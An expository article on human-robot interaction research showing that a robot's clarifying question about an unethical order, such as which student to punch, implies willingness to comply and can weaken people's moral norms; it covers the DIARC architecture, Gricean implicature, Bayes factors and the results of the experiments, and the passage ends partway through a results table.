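# When a robot asks a clarifying question about an unethical request: implied willingness and its effect on moral norms

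## Robots that take spoken orders and ask questions

People often leave something out when they give a robot spoken orders, and a robot that cannot work out what they meant usually has to ask. A question about what a speaker meant is called a clarification request. Roboticists have written software that produces these questions, mostly with harmless errands in mind. Since 2018, Tom Williams, Ryan Blake Jackson and colleagues at the Colorado School of Mines have argued that the same questions can do damage when the robot ought to refuse the order.

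*Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests* (Jackson and Williams, 2022) uses a made-up exchange as its example. A person tells a robot, "I'd like you to punch the student." This could mean either of two students, so the robot asks, "Do you mean Alice or Bob?" The person says Alice, and the robot refuses because its rules forbid punching Alice. No one is harmed, and the rules have worked as their designers intended. But the robot's question treated punching a student as an ordinary task with a detail missing, and its refusal to punch Alice doesn't rule out punching Bob.

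Jackson and Williams claim that the robot's question has two effects in exchanges of this kind. First, it misleads the listener into thinking that the robot would punch at least one of the students, when in fact it would have refused either way. Second, it weakens the listener's own sense of the norm against punching people. The first effect could occur without the second, since a person could be wrong about the robot and keep the same views about violence. The second claim is more surprising, but it is also limited. Jackson and Williams write of people's "perception or application" of a norm within the current context, which allows for someone who judges this act in this room more leniently without having changed their mind about such acts in general.

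Williams (2018) argued that a robot may signal a willingness to do something its own ethical programming would prevent, just by asking for clarification. The idea first appeared in *Toward Ethical Natural Language Generation for Human-Robot Interaction*, a two-page late-breaking report at the ACM/IEEE International Conference on Human-Robot Interaction in Chicago in March 2018. In that report, Williams also criticized researchers for ignoring the ethics of the sentences their robots generate. Williams (2018) added preliminary results in a paper for a workshop on long-term human-robot teams at the same conference.

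Several fuller papers followed. Williams, Jackson and Lockshin (2018), in *A Bayesian Analysis of Moral Norm Malleability during Clarification Dialogues*, asked people to read about a robot and an order to destroy a computer. Jackson and Williams (2018), in *Robot: Asker of Questions and Changer of Norms?*, added a comparison group who read about a harmless order. Jackson and Williams (2019), in *Language-Capable Robots may Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms*, replaced the written descriptions with videos of a real robot. They proposed a remedy in *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests*, which appeared as a preprint in 2020 and as a journal article in February 2022. The journal article contains the exchange about Alice and Bob.

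### Why a robot should ask at all

None of these papers argues that robots should stop asking questions. In their 2019 paper, Jackson and Williams start with a case where asking is clearly right. A person says, "I'd like you to bring me the cup," and the robot knows of two, one red and one blue. Even if the robot thinks one is slightly more likely, it may do well to ask which, because a question is probably much less trouble than correcting a wrong physical action.

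As an invented example, suppose a robot is 60 percent sure that a person wants the red cup. If it doesn't ask, it will bring the wrong cup four times in ten. If each wrong trip wastes a minute, guessing wastes 24 seconds on average, while asking takes perhaps five. But if a wrong guess takes only five seconds to undo, guessing wastes two seconds on average and asking is slower. Jackson and Williams mention spoken telephone menus as a real case where it is more efficient for the system to pick an option than to ask. A robot, however, moves physical objects, and some of its actions, such as dropping the cup, cannot be undone.

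This argument for asking applies only if the answer will change what the robot does next. The answer matters in the example of the cups but not in that of Alice and Bob, where the robot will refuse whichever name it hears. Asking which person is meant therefore takes time and has no benefit, even apart from what the question might imply.

A robot told "Bring me the mug" can ask for clarification in several ways. It might ask what "the mug" refers to, whether the person means the red mug, or whether they mean the red mug or the blue one. The last form, a which-one question, asks only which target the speaker has in mind. This form causes the problem in the punching example, but designers had decent reasons for choosing it. Williams and Scheutz (2017), in *Resolution of Referential Ambiguity in Human-Robot Dialogue Using Dempster-Shafer Theoretic Pragmatics*, asked 30 people on Mechanical Turk,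 Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, to imagine telling a robot to pick up a mug from a table with several on it. With two mugs to choose from, 70 percent preferred that the robot name both instead of asking "Which mug would you like?" With three mugs only 20 percent did, and with four to six the share was even lower.

Eighty percent of the same people preferred "Would you like the red mug or the green mug?" to "Do you mean the red mug or the green mug?", and Williams and Scheutz concluded that a robot's question should show that it has understood what the speaker wants done. The survey was small and the mugs were imagined, but the advice seems sound for harmless requests like this one. Applied to a violent order, it produces something like "Would you like me to run over Tina Perez or Tina Ortiz?", the example that Williams and colleagues used a year later. With that wording, the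 robot shows that it understands the order but also offers to run someone over.

### The terms of the problem

Williams and Scheutz illustrate the relevant kind of ambiguity with a disaster-relief story. A robot named Cindy and a man named Bob have just left a kitchen with two medical kits in it, one on a table and one on a counter. Bob asks, "Can you go back to the kitchen and grab the medical kit?" His words are ambiguous in two ways. He could be asking whether Cindy is able to get the kit or politely telling her to get it, and "the medical kit" could mean either kit. The second is referential ambiguity, where a phrase could refer to more than one thing, and it is the kind that matters in the punching example.

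Referential ambiguity differs from ignorance. The software that Williams and Scheutz describe asks a question when a phrase could refer to more than one thing. If Bob sends Cindy to the room at the end of the hall and she has never seen such a room, the software does not ask, because the phrase could mean only one room. It assumes that the room exists and carries on.

Reference resolution is the step in which a system links a phrase to a particular thing in the world. If it leaves more than one candidate, the order has more than one interpretation, meaning a complete reading in which every phrase is linked to a particular thing. Jackson and Williams write these interpretations in a simple logical notation. "Could you please point to the box?" contains the action did(self, pointTo(X)), where X is not yet settled. If the robot can see two boxes, there are two interpretations, did(self, pointTo(box1))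 and did(self, pointTo(box2)). "Punch the student" likewise has two, one for Alice and one for Bob. Both involve punching a person, so a rule against punching people excludes both.

A moral norm is a shared rule about which acts are permissible. Williams and colleagues (2018) follow a common view in behavioural ethics that people build these rules together rather than being born with them, and that the rules last only as long as members of the community obey them, pass them on and enforce them. A member who appears ready to break a norm may therefore draw a rebuke or slightly weaken the norm. The worry about robots also assumes that people treat a talking robot enough like a member of the community for its apparent attitude to matter.

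An act is permissible if the norms allow it, and feasible if the robot can do it in its present situation. Fetching a cup from a locked cupboard is permissible but not feasible for a robot without the key. Punching Alice is forbidden, but the robot may well be able to do it. In the moral check, the system tests whether an act, or a state it leads to, is forbidden. The check has to cover resulting states because an act that is allowed in itself can still have a bad result. Carrying a tray breaks no rule, for example, but it might leave hot soup within a child's reach.

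"Permissible" also has a narrower meaning in the software than it has for the people in the experiments. The robot treats an act as permissible if it involves nothing its programmers have listed as forbidden. Participants gave their own opinions, rating on a scale from impermissible to permissible how morally permissible they thought an act would be and how permissible they thought the robot would believe it to be.

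DIARC (Distributed Integrated Cognition Affect and Reflection) is a robot software architecture with connected components for perception, language, memory and choosing goals. Jackson and Williams wrote in 2022 that, to their knowledge, it was the only current architecture that could both reason about moral rules and generate clarification requests. They described the problem as it occurs in DIARC and built their remedy there. The problem arises in the punching example because the software asks its question before it runs the moral check.

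### How to read a Bayes factor

Williams, Jackson and their colleagues report much of their evidence as Bayes factors. A Bayes factor is how many times more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under another. Suppose a coin is either fair or biased to land heads four times in five, and four tosses all come up heads. A fair coin does this 6.25 percent of the time (0.5 to the fourth power) and the biased coin about 41 percent of the time (0.8 to the fourth power). The Bayes factor is 41 divided by 6.25, or about 6.6 in favour of the biased coin.

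This does not mean that the coin is 6.6 times more likely to be biased than fair, because that also depends on how plausible a biased coin was to begin with. The updated odds are the prior odds multiplied by the Bayes factor. Tendeiro et al. (2024), in *Diagnosing the Misuse of the Bayes Factor in Applied Research*, work through a case with a factor of 5. Someone who gave the hypothesis a prior probability of 0.80, or odds of 4 to 1, arrives at odds of 20 to 1, which is a probability of 0.952. By the same arithmetic, a sceptic who started at 0.10 would be correct to arrive at only about 0.36 from the same data.

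A Bayes factor measures the strength of the evidence, not the size of an effect. The strength of the evidence grows with the amount of data as well as with the size of the effect. Suppose another coin lands heads 51 percent of the time, and 100,000 tosses give 51,000 heads. That result is nearly half a billion times more probable with a 51 percent coin than with a fair one, yet the bias is too slight for anyone to notice in an ordinary game. The first coin had a huge bias but produced a factor of only 6.6, because it was tossed only four times. The robot researchers used a statistics program called JASP. *The JASP guidelines for conducting and reporting a Bayesian analysis* (van Doorn, van den Bergh and colleagues, 2020) recommends a Bayes factor for finding out whether an effect exists and a separate estimate, with a range of plausible values, for finding out how big it is.

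Unlike the hypotheses about the biased coins, the hypothesis that the robot's question raises people's ratings doesn't include an exact figure. The analyst therefore has to specify in advance how probable shifts of various sizes would be, and the Bayes factor depends partly on that choice. Tendeiro et al. describe a common default for comparing two groups, which gives even odds that the true difference is less than about 0.7 standard deviations (the standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread). The choice matters most in small samples. Williams and colleagues, who had 47 participants, used JASP's default settings and then varied them to see whether the result depended on them.

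They also note that researchers generally take a factor of 100 or more as "extreme evidence". "Extreme" describes the strength of the evidence, not the size of the effect. A factor in the thousands could accompany a shift of one point or three on a seven-point scale, so readers need the ratings to tell how large the shift was.

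## Why the software asks before it judges

The demonstration in *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests* uses a simulated robot and five objects: a mug, two notebooks (one red and one green) and two vases (one plastic and one fragile). The robot has a rule against destroying any object. If a person says "Destroy the mug," it answers, "I cannot destroy the mug because destroy is forbidden action." But when told "Destroy the notebook," the robot running the older version of the software asked whether the person wanted it to destroy the green notebook or the red one. The same rule covers both orders, which differ only in that the scene contains one mug and two notebooks.

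The difference comes from how DIARC processes an order. DIARC has separate components that run in parallel, each at its own pace, and exchange messages written as logical expressions (Scheutz, Williams and colleagues, *An Overview of the Distributed Integrated Cognition Affect and Reflection DIARC Architecture*). For a spoken order, the components work as a chain, with each one's output becoming the next one's input. The table follows both orders along the chain, using the notation from the earlier example of pointing to a box.

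| Step | Output for "Destroy the mug" | Output for "Destroy the notebook" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Speech recognition | The sentence as text | The sentence as text |
| Parsing | destroy(X), where X is a mug | destroy(X), where X is a notebook |
| Inference of indirect meaning | want(human, did(self, destroy(X))) | want(human, did(self, destroy(X))) |
| Reference resolution | did(self, destroy(mug1)) | did(self, destroy(notebook1)) or did(self, destroy(notebook2)) |
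| What happens next | Moral check, then refusal | Question to the speaker |

### From sound to a definite order

DIARC works with any speech recognizer that turns sound into text, and the demonstration used a free one called Sphinx-4. The recognizer passes on only its best guess, so if it outputs "break" when the speaker said "brake", the later steps work with the wrong word.

The parser takes the text one word at a time and looks each word up in a dictionary. Each entry lists the word, how it can combine with its neighbours, and the piece of logic it contributes. Once the pieces form a complete command, the parser outputs a formula and marks which parts of it refer to things in the world. At this stage the formula already contains the verb, but "the notebook" is only a description, and X could be anything that fits it.

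In the third step, DIARC infers what the speaker wants, which may differ from the literal meaning of the words. Briggs, Williams and Scheutz (2017) found in experiments that people tend to phrase their orders to robots indirectly, especially in situations with strong social conventions. "Can you get the ball?" is literally a question about ability, and DIARC has rules that turn it into a request. "Destroy the notebook" is already direct, so DIARC has little to infer and outputs that the human wants the robot to destroy X.

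Reference resolution then tries to replace X with a particular thing. DIARC's algorithm for this, POWER (Probabilistic Open-World Entity Resolution), uses a set of "consultants", each of which gives access to one store of knowledge, such as one about visible objects or one about people. A consultant lists candidates and estimates how likely each is to fit the description. POWER builds up the possible matches piece by piece and drops any whose probability falls below a threshold. This leaves one candidate for "the mug" and two equally likely candidates for "the notebook".

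An order with a single candidate goes on to the Goal Manager, the component that decides what the robot does. The Goal Manager searches a database that lists the conditions that must hold before, during and after each action. It selects an action, runs the moral check, and then confirms that the starting conditions hold before the robot moves. "Destroy the mug" reaches the moral check and fails it.

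The check comes this late because its designers built it into the robot's system for carrying out actions, not its system for understanding language. *Towards Morally Sensitive Action Selection for Autonomous Social Robots* (Scheutz, Malle and Briggs, 2015) describes the action system as a first attempt at one that could detect some norm violations. The system could also consult an ethical reasoner when every available action would break a norm, and it recorded the robot's actions so that the robot could justify them afterwards.

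### Where the question comes in

In the older software, the command "Destroy the notebook" never reached the Goal Manager. When reference resolution returned two candidate notebooks, the software immediately composed a question that named both. It then ran the language steps roughly in reverse, choosing the wording, finding a property to describe each notebook by, and turning the text into speech. The moral check examined actions that the robot was considering as goals, and Williams and colleagues write that at this point, as far as the system was concerned, there was "no action under consideration."

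The missing detail shouldn't have mattered for this rule. The robot was forbidden to destroy anything, so a check could in principle have rejected did(self, destroy(X)) without a value for X. Other rules do depend on the object. The same robot had a rule against getting the fragile vase but none against getting the plastic one, so it could not judge "Get the vase" without considering which vase that might mean.

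The same is true of the other grounds for refusing an order. In *Why and How Robots Should Say 'No'*, Briggs, Williams and colleagues list five conditions for accepting an order to do X: the robot should know how to do X, be physically able to do it, be free to do it now, be obliged by its role to do it, and break no norm by doing it. A robot might know how to pick up notebooks but be unable to reach the green one. So it is reasonable for the robot to wait for a complete order and then check all five conditions at once, provided it says nothing in the meantime that depends on the result.

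Jackson and Williams note that clarification systems typically ask as soon as they find an ambiguity, before working out what the speaker intends or whether the robot could or should do it. One reason for this was speed, since any planning for an interpretation that the answer rules out is wasted.

Modular design also played a part. Developers can replace DIARC's speech recognizer without rebuilding the rest, and someone working on how it asks clarifying questions can leave moral rules to the component that handles them. But Jackson and Williams warn that when one component does all the moral reasoning, it is tempting to bypass that component to improve performance.

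The third reason is that designers had harmless errands in mind. Williams and Scheutz, for instance, evaluated their robot's questions using a table of water bottles, markers and mugs. A moral check would have passed every candidate in such a test, so the robot would have asked the same question whether the check came first or last. Such tests could not have revealed the problem, which is probably the main reason it stayed hidden.

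### How other systems chose their questions

Researchers outside the DIARC group also developed methods for robots to ask questions, and these left out the same consideration. In *Toward Information Theoretic Human-Robot Dialog* (Tellex, Thaker and colleagues, 2012), the robot estimated how uncertain it was about what each phrase in a command referred to and asked about the most uncertain one. It then combined the command, the question and the answer in a single probabilistic model.

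Such methods usually measure uncertainty by entropy, which is highest when the possibilities are equally likely. Suppose a person tells a robot, "Put the notebook on the desk." If the robot assigns equal probability to two notebooks, the entropy for "the notebook" is 1 bit. If it assigns 90 percent probability to one of two desks, the entropy for "the desk" is about 0.47 bits, so it should ask about the notebook. The calculation covers only what the words refer to, so the entropy for "the notebook" would still be 1 bit if the order were to destroy it.

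Marge and Rudnicky (2015), in *Miscommunication Recovery in Physically Situated Dialogue*, studied what people thought a robot should say. Thirty people on Mechanical Turk watched a search-and-rescue robot in a virtual environment, heard an operator give it an order such as "Move to the table," and typed the robot's reply. When an order had two possible meanings, 74 percent of the 285 replies listed the options and only 14 percent asked a yes-or-no question, the shorter form that Marge and Rudnicky had expected people to use. The instructions partly explain this, because they ruled out questions like "which one?" that would not give the robot enough information. Still, the result gave designers a reason to prefer questions that list the options.

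The study sorted orders by how many possible actions they left the robot: one, more than one (ambiguous) or none (impossible). "Destroy the notebook" doesn't fit this scheme well, because it leaves the robot two possible actions, neither of which is permissible. When participants recognized an order as impossible, they most often proposed an alternative (41 percent of replies), such as going to a lamp in front of the robot when there was none behind it. So people adapted their replies when the robot couldn't carry out an order, but the study included no orders that the robot could carry out and ought to refuse. Marge and Rudnicky later built a method for handling miscommunication into TeamTalk, a working spoken-dialogue system, and described it in *Miscommunication Detection and Recovery in Situated Human–Robot Dialogue* (2019).

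Williams and Scheutz's 2017 version of DIARC came closer to avoiding the problem. It resolved references first and then inferred what the speaker wanted, the reverse of the order in the table. In their demonstration, a person says "I need the medkit" to a simulated robot that has two in its memory. The robot gives them probabilities of 0.82 and 0.92 of fitting the description, then rescales these to 0.471 and 0.529 so they add up to one. It also has a rule, with a confidence of between 90 and 99 percent, that a person who says they need something wants the robot to bring it.

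Applying the rule produces two possible goals, one for each medkit. Each goal has a probability range instead of a single probability, to reflect uncertainty about the rule. The range is 0.424 to 0.576 for the first medkit and 0.476 to 0.524 for the second. The lower end of each range is the earlier probability multiplied by 0.9. The software treats a goal as needing clarification if its range is wide or centres on a value close to 0.5. Both ranges centre on 0.5, so the robot forms an intention to find out which goal is right, which automatically leads to a question.

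This version therefore had specific actions to consider before it asked. If the robot had been ordered to destroy a notebook and had a rule for interpreting that order, the two goals would have been to destroy the first notebook and to destroy the second. A moral check could have examined both, but the software used them only to build its question.

Before the robot spoke, the software ran each possible sentence back through its own rules of interpretation to make sure it wouldn't communicate anything the robot did not believe. To catch a clarifying question that implied the robot would destroy a notebook, the software would have needed a rule that such questions suggest willingness, and a judgment about whether the robot was willing. Jackson and Williams count this line of work as a partial exception to the usual practice, but describe its inferences as very shallow and note that nothing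 connected them to moral reasoning.

### What the later refusal reveals

Suppose the person answers the robot's question with "the green one." The order now refers to only one object, so it goes to the Goal Manager and fails the moral check, and the robot refuses it, as it does "Destroy the mug." If the rule against destroying things had been missing, or the check had not worked, the robot would have destroyed the notebook. Nobody added a rule after the robot asked its question, so it already had the right rule but applied it too late.

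The rule is simple, and applying it correctly is little evidence of how the robot would handle a real moral dilemma. But better moral reasoning or more rules would not have prevented the question about the notebooks, because the robot would not have consulted any of its rules before asking. *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests* therefore keeps DIARC's existing moral rules and applies them to each candidate before the robot asks anything.

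## How a question can imply willingness to act

A person who hears the robot ask "Do you mean Alice or Bob?" cannot see that it has yet to run its moral check. They have only the question, which doesn't state what the robot would or wouldn't do. The philosopher Paul Grice developed a general account of how listeners infer what a speaker's words don't state. In *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests*, Jackson and Williams offer Grice's account as one possible explanation of why the robot's question misleads people.

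### Grice's account

*Logic and Conversation* (Grice, 1975) gives the example of a man who has taken a job at a bank. Someone asks how he is getting on, and a friend answers that he likes his colleagues and "hasn't been to prison yet." The friend hasn't called the man dishonest, but the listener may well conclude that he is the sort of person who might steal. Grice calls this an implicature, which is something the words do not literally state but a listener infers from them.

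Grice explained implicatures with his cooperative principle, the principle that people in a conversation expect one another to contribute whatever its purpose requires at that stage. One of the more specific maxims under this principle is the maxim of relation, "Be relevant." Under the maxims of quantity, a speaker should give as much information as the conversation needs, and no more. Grice wasn't sure that "no more" deserved its own maxim, since relevance might already cover it, but he noted that extra information can mislead a listener who assumes it has a point.

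These maxims are about giving information, whereas the robot is asking for it. Jackson and Williams extend them so that people should also request only information that is relevant and needed. Grice gives this some support. He admitted that he had stated the maxims as if people talked only to exchange information, and that they would also have to cover attempts to direct other people's actions. He also compared conversation with practical help. Someone mixing a cake doesn't expect a helper to hand over a good book, or even an oven cloth, which will be useful only later. By the same reasoning, a helper who asks "The big bowl or the small one?" is presumably about to fetch a bowl.

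Grice gave a general pattern for working out an implicature. Applied to the punching example, it goes roughly like this:

1. The robot has asked which student the person means.
2. Nothing suggests that the robot has stopped cooperating, so its question should bear on the business at hand, which is carrying out the order.
3. The answer bears on that only if it affects what the robot does next.
4. If the robot were going to refuse whichever name it heard, the answer would have no effect.
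5. So there must be at least one student whom the robot would punch.
6. The robot can expect the person to reason this way, and it has done nothing to prevent it.

The fourth and fifth steps are easier to see with all the possibilities laid out.

| If the person says "Alice" | If the person says "Bob" | Does the answer affect what the robot does? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It punches Alice | It punches Bob | Yes |
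| It punches Alice | It refuses | Yes |
| It refuses | It punches Bob | Yes |
| It refuses | It refuses | No |

The question is pointless only for a robot that would refuse both orders, so that is the only possibility the listener can rule out, even though it is the true one. Grice observed that a speaker who breaks a maxim without drawing attention to it is liable to mislead. The robot's question is an example, because it sounds like ordinary helpfulness and gives the listener no reason to look for another explanation.

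The sixth step is true of most human speakers but not of this robot. Grice's definition requires the speaker to think that the listener can work out what the speaker is suggesting, and the older DIARC software had no such expectation about its question. The robot therefore implicates nothing in Grice's sense, and the listener has applied a rule for human speakers to a machine that doesn't follow it. But the argument only requires that people treat the robot as if it knew what its words suggest. Jackson and Williams think that people do, but the research they cite is about whether people expect robots to pick up hints in human speech. That people also expect robots to be aware of their own hints seems a small further assumption.

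### Habermas and truthful intentions

Williams and colleagues gave a different explanation in 2018. They started from the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas's view that anyone who says something makes four claims: that the utterance is comprehensible, that its content is true, that it is appropriate, and that the speaker is truthful about their intentions. They argued that the robot's clarification request may violate the fourth claim.

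They hold that the harmless question "Do you mean the red mug or the blue mug?" is truthful if and only if the speaker intends to bring one of the mugs but isn't sure which. The robot, however, asks in order to find out what "the mug" refers to so that it can continue processing the sentence. This discrepancy doesn't matter with mugs, because the robot will fetch one anyway. But when the robot asks which Tina to run over, its question expresses an intention it will never have.

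This account identifies what is wrong with the question but assumes that the question expresses an intention to act. Grice's account is more useful here because he tries to derive that assumption from something more basic.

The condition Williams and colleagues set also seems too strict. Suppose a manager asks an office worker for "the report," and the worker has two, either of which might be confidential. The worker asks which one the manager means so that they know which one to check. The question is honest even though the worker doesn't yet intend to hand over either report. Grice's account fits this case because the answer affects what the worker does next. But the case weakens the conclusion a listener may draw, from "would hand over at least one" to "might hand over at least one."

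The two accounts also differ on a robot that states its purpose. Suppose it says, "I'm only trying to work out which student you mean." The statement is truthful about the robot's intention, so it satisfies Habermas's fourth claim even if the robot is certain to refuse. By Grice's standard, the robot is still asking for information it has no use for. Both accounts predict that people who hear the ordinary question will think the robot more willing to act, so the experiments cannot distinguish between them.

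### What a refusal leaves open

Jackson and Williams point out that if the person answers "Alice" and the robot refuses, the person may still think the robot would have agreed if the answer had been "Bob."

From the robot's question, the listener has concluded that it would punch at least one of Alice and Bob. If the listener still believes this after the robot refuses to punch Alice, it follows that the robot would punch Bob. The robot has to rule out punching either of them to contradict the conclusion that it would punch at least one.

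A sensible listener might instead drop the first conclusion, probably depending on the reason the robot gives. In the made-up exchange, the robot says, "I cannot punch Alice because it is forbidden," where "it" could mean punching Alice or punching anyone. The robot in the notebook demonstration gave a less ambiguous reason, "destroy is forbidden action," which applied to every object in the room. If it had refused to destroy the green notebook in those words, the listener would have had good reason to think the red one was safe too. So the argument about partial refusal is sound when the reason is narrow ("not Alice") but much weaker when it is general ("no punching").

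None of the four experiments by Williams, Jackson and their colleagues measured how much a refusal would undo the effect of the robot's clarifying question, because in all of them the exchange stopped at that question. In the last experiment, the robot asks which of two cash boxes it should steal. Jackson and Williams acknowledge that the two missing steps, the person's choice and the robot's refusal, might have reduced the difference between their groups, but they doubt that these steps would have eliminated it. They add that the person would still have been briefly wrong about the robot. That seems right, though a false belief that the robot corrects a sentence later is less worrying than a lasting one.

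### Where the inference can fail

Grice thought that a speaker can cancel an implicature by adding a few words, and that context can cancel it too. The robot could say, "I won't destroy either computer, but which one did you mean?" This sounds odd because the listener can no longer see why the robot is asking, but it isn't a contradiction, as "I'm an only child, but my sister isn't" would be. So willingness is not part of the question's literal meaning.

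Context could also cancel the implicature. In the two 2018 studies, Williams and colleagues and then Jackson and Williams told participants that the robot had "recently undergone some rudimentary ethical training." Participants might have inferred that it would never destroy important equipment, whatever it asked, but their ratings of the robot's attitude still rose. This was a weak test, though, because "rudimentary" also suggests that the training had gaps.

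The inference also relies on an assumption about why the robot is asking. A security guard who overhears a plan to punch "the student" may well ask which student, so that they can warn that person. A robot that reported violent orders to someone would also need a name, and a listener who knew this would have no reason to think it willing to carry them out. Grice held that when several explanations would each make sense of what a speaker said, the implicature is indeterminate between them. Willingness is the obvious explanation of the robot's question when its job is to follow orders, though there are other possible explanations.

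Perhaps the most serious alternative is that the robot hasn't considered the matter yet. Linguists often classify clarification requests by how much the asker has understood so far. Schlangen's *Causes and Strategies for Requesting Clarification in Dialogue* describes a sequence in which a listener makes contact, recognizes the words, parses the sentence, settles what its phrases refer to, and only later recognizes what the speaker intends. In one of Schlangen's examples, a person hears "Please give me the double torx" (a kind of screwdriver) and asks, "Which one?" This person is still settling a reference, which comes before recognizing intentions. A listener who applied this sequence to the robot would conclude only that it was stuck on a phrase, and in the case of DIARC they would be right.

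Probably few listeners think this way, because people don't usually behave like that. A person who objected to punching students could say so without knowing which student the speaker meant, so asking which one suggests that they don't object. It would also be alarming if a person needed time to decide whether to punch a student. Even a listener who thinks the robot is undecided still misunderstands it, though less badly, because they believe it might punch someone when its rules forbid it.

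In their 2019 video study, Jackson and Williams asked participants how much experience they had with robots and artificial intelligence, because they thought more experienced people might see a robot's hints of willingness as accidental. Experience made no discernible difference, but the average answer was about 2 on a scale from 1 to 7, and only six of the 58 participants rated themselves 4 or above, so the study had little chance of detecting one.

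The rating scales also have a limitation. Williams and colleagues asked people to rate whether the robot would comply, on a scale from certain that it would not to certain that it would. A higher rating could mean that someone now expected the robot to obey, or only that they were less sure it would refuse. The later experiments replaced this question with one about whether the robot would believe the act to be permissible. This is a less direct test of Grice's conclusion, because people sometimes do things they believe are wrong.

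### Which one, whether and why

Not every clarification request takes the act for granted. *The Theory and Use of Clarification Requests in Dialogue* (Purver, 2004) classifies the requests people make, using corpora and experiments, and describes CLARIE, a text-based system that asked some of its own, including questions about ambiguous references. An earlier paper, *On the Means for Clarification in Dialogue* (Purver, Ginzburg and Healey), covers about 150,000 words of transcribed British speech. Nearly half of the clarification requests meant something like "Are you asking (or telling me) that…?" About 35 percent concerned which word the speaker had said, and about 15 percent concerned what a word or phrase meant or referred to.

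This classification groups questions by what the asker wants to know about the earlier utterance. It doesn't cover whether the asker would comply with a request, so it can't show which questions imply willingness. We can still apply Grice's test to each type of question by asking what kind of robot would have a use for the answer.

As the table of possibilities showed, a which-one question is useful only to a robot that might act on some answer. A confirmation question asks whether the speaker wants the act at all, so it is useful even to a robot that would never do it. Williams and colleagues suggested the reply "Do you really want me to destroy a computer?" for later study. If the person says no, perhaps because they misspoke, the robot can drop the matter, and if they say yes, it can refuse.

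Williams and colleagues call such questions "ethically unambiguous," which seems too optimistic. Computer users are used to messages that ask whether they really want to delete a file, and the computer deletes it once they say yes. Someone who expects a robot to work the same way could hear its question as a last chance to back out before it acts. Tone of voice may matter a good deal. Purver and colleagues found two cases in their transcripts that they couldn't classify as ordinary requests for clarification, because the speakers were expressing surprise, amusement or outrage. Both speakers used a stock phrase such as "What?" or repeated a fragment of what the other person had said. A person can express shock by asking "Punch the student?", but a robot with a flat synthetic voice might sound as if it were only confirming an instruction.

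A purpose question asks what the speaker wants the act for. Schlöder and Fernández (2015), in *Clarifying Intentions in Dialogue*, distinguish between recognizing someone's intention and adopting it. Someone who asks "What do you want?" is having trouble recognizing the intention, while someone who asks "Why should we do this?" has understood the proposal but hasn't yet accepted it. To test the distinction in real speech, they took 338 possible clarification requests from recorded meetings in which people role-played a team designing a television remote control. They classed 53 as questions about recognizing an intention and 77 as questions about adopting one. Two expert annotators both judged a third of the material, and their agreement across all five categories was 0.76, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

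People do ask questions that withhold acceptance of a proposal, and trained readers can identify them fairly reliably. But the category also includes questions from people who need information to carry out the proposal. One example is "How do you do it?", asked after someone says to do something quickly. A robot that responded to "Destroy the computer" with "How do I do it?" would sound at least as willing as one that asked which computer.

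"Why do you want me to do that?" is better, but it still implies that the robot would destroy a computer for a good enough reason, since otherwise it would have no use for the answer. That may be true. As Jackson and Williams point out, knocking over a computer might not violate a norm if the computer was already broken. But for a robot with an absolute rule, like the one in the notebook demonstration, no reason would make a difference, so asking why would mislead in much the same way as asking which one.

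These comparisons are arguments about what a cooperative listener ought to infer. The four experiments measured reactions only to which-one questions, not to confirmation or purpose questions. They compared those reactions with people's earlier ratings, or with reactions to a which-one question about a harmless act or to a refusal.

### "Do you mean" and "Should I"

A which-one question can take several forms. "Do you mean the left one?" asks about what the speaker said. "Should I destroy the left one?" asks what the robot should do, and a yes gives it permission to act. The first question fairly describes the information the older DIARC software needed. The second treats the destruction as the speaker's decision, and on Grice's account it should suggest willingness more strongly. Grice expected most implicatures to survive a change of wording that preserves what is said, but these two questions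 ask different things.

Some experiments had the robot ask what the speaker meant, and others had it ask what it should do. Williams and colleagues had the robot ask, "Do you mean the one on the left," and offer the one on the right as the alternative. Jackson and Williams changed this to "Should I destroy" in their 2018 study, and in the 2019 videos the robot began with "Should I knock over." In the cash-box experiment, the robot asked, "Do you mean that you want me to steal," and named both boxes. This question is about the speaker's meaning, but it also names the crime, so the listener can hardly think the robot missed the word "steal."

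People's ratings moved in the predicted direction with every wording. We can't tell from the size of the shifts which wording is worse, because the experiments also differed in the act, in whether people read or watched the exchange, and in what the researchers compared it with. Only Williams and Scheutz compared similar wordings directly. In their mug survey, they asked people which question they would rather hear, not what either question led them to believe about the robot.

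## Four experiments on what people conclude from the question

Williams and colleagues, and later Jackson and Williams, ran four experiments in all to find out how likely people are to infer from a robot's clarification request that it would do the thing it asks about, and what harm that inference might do. The experiments had 245 participants in total, all Americans working through Mechanical Turk and about a third of them women. Some read about a robot and others watched one on video, but none spoke to one.

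All four experiments asked people whether it would be morally permissible for the robot to do something harmful, and whether the robot would believe it was permissible. The table gives the Bayes factors for these two questions. The comparisons differ between rows, so the factors can't be used to rank the experiments by effect size.

| Experiment | What people read or saw | Compared with | People | Bayes factor, robot's supposed view | Bayes factor, people's own view |
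| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Williams and colleagues, 2018 | Written order to destroy a computer, then a which-one question | The same people's earlier ratings | 47 | 1,319 | 1,069 |
| Jackson and Williams, 2018 | Written order to destroy a computer, then a which-one question | Written order to inspect a computer, then a which-one question | 60 | 9,398 | 107 |
| Jackson and Williams, 2019 | Video of an order to knock over a computer, then a which-one question | Video of an order to inspect a computer, then a which-one question | 58 | 331 | 310 |
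| *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests*, 2022 | Video of an order to steal a cash box, then a which-one question | Video of the same order, then a refusal | 80 | 12,924 | 18.7 |

### Ratings before and after the question

In the first experiment, participants first read that robots should behave ethically and not, for example, intentionally damage people's property. They then imagined a robot with two computers in front of it, which the text called "important pieces of laboratory equipment." Williams and colleagues chose computers so that damaging them would seem wrong but hurt no one. They didn't specify the robot's appearance because they wanted a baseline that didn't depend on any particular machine.

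Each participant answered three questions on 7-point scales: whether it would be morally permissible for the robot to destroy one of the computers, whether the robot would believe it was permissible, and whether the robot would comply if the participant asked it to. Participants then imagined telling the robot, "Destroy the computer," and hearing it ask whether they meant the one on the left or the one on the right, and they answered the same three questions again. The session took 4.2 minutes on average.

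| Question | Average before | Average after | Rise | Bayes factor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Would the robot believe it permissible? | 3.13 (1.93) | 4.62 (1.98) | 1.49 | 1,319 |
| Would the robot comply? | 4.15 (1.90) | 5.17 (1.74) | 1.02 | 1,099 |
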